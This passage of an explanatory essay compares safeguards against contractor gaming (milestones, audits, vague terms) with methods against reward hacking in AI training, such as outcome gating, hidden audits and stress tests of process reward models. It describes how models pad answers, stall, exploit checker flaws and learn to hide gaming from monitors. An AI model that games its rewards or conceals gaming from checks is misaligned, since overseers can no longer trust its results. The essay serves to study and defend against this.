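| Final check only, a corrected version of that method | 26.6% |
| PRM score for the whole answer | 10.0% |
| The same PRM score, with the gate | 26.7% |
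| PRM credit for each step, without the gate | 21.7% |
| PRM credit for each step, with the gate | 27.8% |

The third and fourth rows are the best evidence for gating, because they use the same PRM in the same way and differ only in the gate. The evidence for using a PRM at all is weaker. The reported gain of about 20% over the standard method is an average of relative increases across tests, and most of it comes from the AMC competition problems, where accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. In percentage points, the average gain is 3.0 over the standard method and 1.2 over the corrected method. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the gain over the standard method was 1.6 points.

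The gate also switches to the PRM often, because before training the small model failed every attempt on 46% of the MATH problems and on 83% of a harder set. The method therefore relies on the PRM most for the harder problems, where PRM scores matched correctness worst.

*VeriGate* includes a proof that adding the same amount to every sum $c_{i,j}$ leaves the credit unchanged, which rules out one kind of gaming but not padding. Suppose one failed answer has two steps, another has four, and every step scores 0.5. The sums are 1 and 0.5 for the short answer, and 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 for the long one. The first step then gets a credit of about +1.7 in the long answer and about −0.2 in the short one, although the two steps are equally good. If the PRM's scores are positive, training could still favour longer answers on problems the model never solves.

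Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, use step scores on every problem but stop them from favouring failed answers as a group. A PRM gives each answer a process score $S_i$, roughly the average of its step scores with a penalty for abrupt changes. Training then uses

$$A_i = A_i^{\text{outcome}} + \lambda\,\tilde{S}_i \qquad\qquad \tilde{S}_i = \begin{cases} S_i & \text{if right} \\ S_i - \text{mean of } S \text{ over the wrong answers} & \text{if wrong} \end{cases}$$

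In their example, a model has to find the largest value of an expression with four variables. The model assumes the variables are all equal and gets ¾, which is wrong, but the argument is tidy and scores 0.736. Wrong answers to that problem score 0.643 on average, so this one gets a bonus of only the difference, 0.093.

The subtraction can determine whether training makes a wrong answer more likely. If two of eight answers are right, each wrong one has an outcome advantage of about −0.58. With $\lambda = 1$, adding the raw score would raise the tidy wrong answer's advantage to +0.16, so training would make that answer more likely. Adding the score after subtraction, 0.093, leaves the advantage at −0.48, so training makes the answer less likely.

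The method reached 74.9% on the MATH-500 problems, compared with 69.7% for training on final answers alone, and 59.0% compared with 52.0% on the 2023 AMC. It used eight attempts per problem instead of sixteen. On the 2024 AIME, however, the version without the subtraction did just as well. These results measure accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence of whether the method reduces gaming.

*Save the Good Prefix* relies on the PRM for less. The PRM only has to find the first mistake in a failed answer, and the steps before it earn partial credit:

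$$A_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ \alpha & \text{if it is wrong and token } t \text{ is in the rewarded part before the first mistake} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, and training subtracts the group's average. Nothing after the first mistake can earn credit, which resembles FAR's rule for cumulative milestones, the ones that depend on earlier milestones.

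Failed answers often begin with correct steps worth rewarding. Of 3,000 failed answers, 88% had at least one correct step before the first mistake, and these steps made up 34% of an answer on average. When a model continued from the correct beginnings of its failed answers to the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, it solved eight problems that it had failed 32 times in a row. Some of that may be due to the extra attempts, because the model got another 32 tries from each correct beginning.

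The method did better than outcome rewards and earlier PRM methods on several sets of problems. Extra steps before the mistake don't increase $\alpha$, so the method avoids the unlimited sums that led Gao and colleagues' model to pad. But it may still reward stalling, because a step that risks a mistake earns 1 if the answer turns out right and 0 if the step is wrong, while harmless filler in an unfinished answer could earn $\alpha$ for certain. A model with a low chance of success might then earn more by adding filler than by trying to finish, much as Popov and colleagues' robot arm kept hold of its brick.

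### Inspecting a sample

Checking everything is expensive when the check needs an engineer or an expert reader, so payers often audit a sample. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested government audits in a randomised experiment on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. It measured missing spending as the difference between each road's official cost and independent engineers' estimate of what it should have cost. Raising the share of projects audited by the government from 4% to 100% reduced missing spending by eight percentage points, and the audits saved more than they cost.

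Inviting more villagers to monitor the projects had little effect on average. It reduced missing wages but not missing materials, and materials made up three-quarters of the spending. Olken suggests a free-rider problem, since a worker who isn't paid has a personal reason to complain, but each villager loses very little when gravel goes missing.

The experiment compares rare audits with guaranteed ones, so it is good evidence that inspection reduces theft, but it doesn't show how well auditing, say, 20% of projects would work.

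In AI training, the counterpart is a hidden final check on some of the attempts. It could be a second set of tests or a person reading the whole solution. Cheng and colleagues used known answers to 10% of their problems for a similar check, but made it an ordinary part of the reward.

Suppose a cheat always passes the visible test and earns 1, while honest attempts earn 0.3 on average. If the designer audits a share $q$ of attempts and takes the reward away from any cheat, cheating earns $1 - q$. Honest work then pays better only if the designer audits more than 70% of attempts. With a further penalty of $P$ for each cheat, the comparison becomes

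$$1 - q\,(1 + P) < 0.3$$

and auditing 10% is enough if $P$ is above 6. A firm might go bankrupt before paying a fine that large. A designer can subtract any number.

Training methods like DeepSeek's limit what a larger penalty can achieve, however, because they divide by the spread of the rewards in each group. If all 16 answers in a group use the same trick and an audit catches one, that answer gets an advantage of about −3.9 whether the penalty is 6 or 600. The other fifteen get +0.26 each, so the effects for and against the trick cancel out. Audits can discourage a trick only while some attempts in the group don't use it, which is a reason to start auditing early.

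People also respond to the prospect of an audit, while a policy mostly learns from audits that have already changed its rewards. Telling a model about a check can also change its behaviour, as it did with Claude Fable 5.2, but the good behaviour may disappear when a check seems unlikely. Penalties from a monitor can also teach a model to hide its gaming rather than stop.

An audit that never affects the reward avoids that problem and can still reveal gaming. *VeriGate* gives an example with two PRMs, one used in training and another kept out of it:

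| Reward during training | Score from the PRM used in training | Score from the other PRM | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM score for the whole answer | 0.51 | 0.03 | 1.7% |
| Step credit with the gate | 0.20 | 0.14 | 1.6% |

The first model scored much higher on the PRM it had trained on and much lower on the other. The gated model's steps were probably more sensible, but it got no more answers right. A second PRM is also an imperfect check, since two PRMs can make the same mistakes.

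Designers can also use audit results to retrain the scorer, as PRIME does after every batch of answers. This goes further than an ordinary contract audit, which catches a cheating contractor but doesn't make the inspector more reliable.

### Keeping the terms vague

Another way to prevent gaming is to hide how the reward works. Jeremy Bentham recommended this for civil service examinations in 1830, because candidates who don't know the questions have to study the whole subject. By contrast, the magazine *U.S. News* published its formula for ranking law schools, and some schools responded by cutting full-time places to raise their median test scores or by creating jobs for their own graduates.

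Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, worked out when vagueness about the pay rule helps. In their model, a worker divides effort between two tasks, and the payer wants a balance of both. Only the worker knows which task is easier. Under any published linear pay rule, at least one type of worker neglects a task entirely. The payer can instead choose at random between two rules, each favouring a different task, without telling the worker which one will apply.

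Suppose the payroll firm has 10 hours for documentation and testing. It can produce 1.1 units of documentation an hour or 1 unit of testing. Rule A pays $100 for each unit of documentation and $20 for each unit of testing, and rule B does the reverse:

| How the firm spends its time | Pay under rule A | Pay under rule B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours on documentation | $1,100 | $220 | $660 |
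| 5 hours on each | $650 | $610 | $630 |

A firm that dislikes risk will give up $30 on average to avoid the chance of earning only $220, so it does both tasks. But the payer has to compensate the firm for the uncertainty. Ederer and colleagues prove that the random scheme does worse than some published contract if the worker's dislike of risk is too weak, or if the payer has little need for balance between the tasks.

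That condition rules out a simple transfer to AI. Reinforcement learning usually raises the average return, so it would favour ten hours of documentation. Switching randomly between two reward formulas is then roughly the same as using their average, but with more noise.

AI designers can get balance more simply, by rewarding whichever of the two scores is lower. Ten hours of documentation then earn nothing and an even split earns 5, even if everyone knows the rule. Ederer and colleagues considered only linear pay rules, partly because people find complicated contracts hard to understand, but that difficulty doesn't arise with a training program.

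Unseen examinations do transfer, but for a different reason, which is that they cover more of the task. If a program has to pass tests drawn at random from a thousand, its average reward depends on all thousand, whereas with ten fixed tests it could memorise the answers. The reward formula won't stay secret, because a policy learns from its rewards which behaviour is rewarded, even if nobody tells it the rule.

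### Testing the inspector

All these safeguards depend on who or what does the checking. An AI designer can try to fool a PRM before relying on it. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, August 2026) did this, starting with correct solutions to school mathematics problems. A search program changed each final answer to a wrong one and edited the text to raise the PRM's score. It tried five kinds of edit, such as a confident conclusion or plausible verification steps, in five sizes each, and kept the most successful edit for each of the 25 combinations.

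An edit counted as an exploit if it turned a right answer into a wrong one and the score still went up. When a solution's score was the average of its step scores, the search found 44 exploits of a Qwen PRM, affecting about 17% of the problems. The largest raised the score by 0.294 on a scale from 0 to 1. When a solution's score was its lowest step score, the search found one exploit.

The reason is simple arithmetic. If a solution has $k$ steps with an average score of $\bar{r}$, adding $m$ steps with an average of $\bar{u}$ changes the overall average by

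$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar{u} - \bar{r})$$

Adding four steps that score 0.9 to four that average 0.6 raises the average to 0.75, but adding steps can't raise the lowest score. In a control test that replaced the deceptive edits with empty padding, the search found 47 exploits. All of them involved padding, so the wording didn't need to be persuasive.

The same weakness could affect Rezaei Ravari and colleagues' method, which uses a version of this PRM and something close to an average. Their subtraction keeps wrong answers from gaining as a group, but a padded wrong answer could still score higher than the other wrong ones.

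Using the lowest score didn't prevent every exploit. On harder problems the search still found 19, though none raised the score by more than about 0.02. A different PRM had exploits in all 25 combinations, but the largest gain was only 0.005, so counting exploits without measuring their size can be misleading.

Shihab and Afrin then retrained the Qwen PRM to give the exploits lower scores and attacked it again. In the first version, the number of exploits fell from 44 to 1. In a stricter version, which used separate problems for the retraining and the new attack, the share of exploitable problems fell from 15% to between 4% and 7%, but the worst exploit shrank only from 0.333 to about 0.2.

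A stress test also can't certify that the worst flaw is gone. To demonstrate this, Shihab and Afrin invented a grid of 576 possible attacks with known severities, the worst of which was 1. They let the search explore the grid and repaired every attack that it reached:

| Share of attacks found and repaired | Worst remaining attack |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.95 |
| 82% | 0.95 |
| 96% | 0.62 |
| 99.8% | 0.15 |

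After repairs to 96% of the grid, at most 4% of the attacks can still be severe, but one of those can be nearly as bad as the original worst. A guarantee about the worst attack needs more information. If the audited attacks have a severity of at most $\varepsilon$, every other possible attack lies within a distance $r$ of an audited one, and severity changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then no attack is worse than

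$$\varepsilon + L\,r$$

Nobody knows how to measure that distance reliably for real text. When Shihab and Afrin put rough numbers from the Qwen PRM into the formula, the limit stayed at 0.48, higher than the worst exploit the search had found, until they had audited all 25 combinations. Those 25 combinations cover very little of what a model could write.

Training makes a checker's worst flaw matter more than its average one. If one attempt in 100,000 hits a flaw, an inspector who sees a few hundred jobs a year will probably never encounter it. A training run with a million attempts would hit it about ten times on average, with less than a 0.01% chance of missing it. Each hit earns a high reward, which makes later attempts more likely to use the flaw. Designers should therefore assume that training will find even rare flaws in the checker.

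### What contractors have and models lack

Contract safeguards depend on consequences outside the contract. A payroll firm that fails an inspection may lose future customers, the city can claim the firm's savings in court, and its directors may be liable for fraud. A model in training has no reputation or savings to lose and no legal liability. Any penalty has to come through the reward, so somebody has to detect the gaming first.

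In other ways the designer's job is easier than the city's. The system can record every step, so an auditor can review any part of an attempt, though the written reasoning may omit some of what influenced the answer. Withholding a reward adds no wage or interest costs. The designer can also repair a check and repeat the run, as Anthropic did in effect when it removed the faulty login tasks from later training. A city can't have the same firm rebuild the same payroll system with no memory of the first contract.

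| Safeguard | Gaming it stops | AI counterpart | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment events that mark real progress | Padding, front-loading | Automatically checked milestones | Department of Defense found effortless events in 10% of contracts; auditors still found many faults after the rules changed |
| Rejecting unbalanced bids | Front-loading | Checking reward weights before training | Little direct evidence; a simple calculation exposes Gao and colleagues' weights |
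| Retained payment and final acceptance | Quitting early, step rewards for failed work | Outcome gating | In *VeriGate*, a gate raised accuracy from 10.0% to 26.7% with the same PRM |
| Warranties | Faults that appear late | Longer tests before the reward, retraining from a saved copy | Safelite used a similar rule, but its effect on quality is unmeasured |
| Audits | Quality shading, false claims | Hidden final checks, retraining the scorer | Olken found eight percentage points less missing spending; PRIME's updated PRM stayed accurate |
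| Vague terms | Neglect of one task | Varied hidden tests, or rewarding the lower of two scores | Ederer and colleagues prove a benefit only for workers who dislike risk enough |
| Vetting the inspector | Exploiting the checker's mistakes | Stress tests of PRMs | Shihab and Afrin cut exploits sharply, but severe ones remained |
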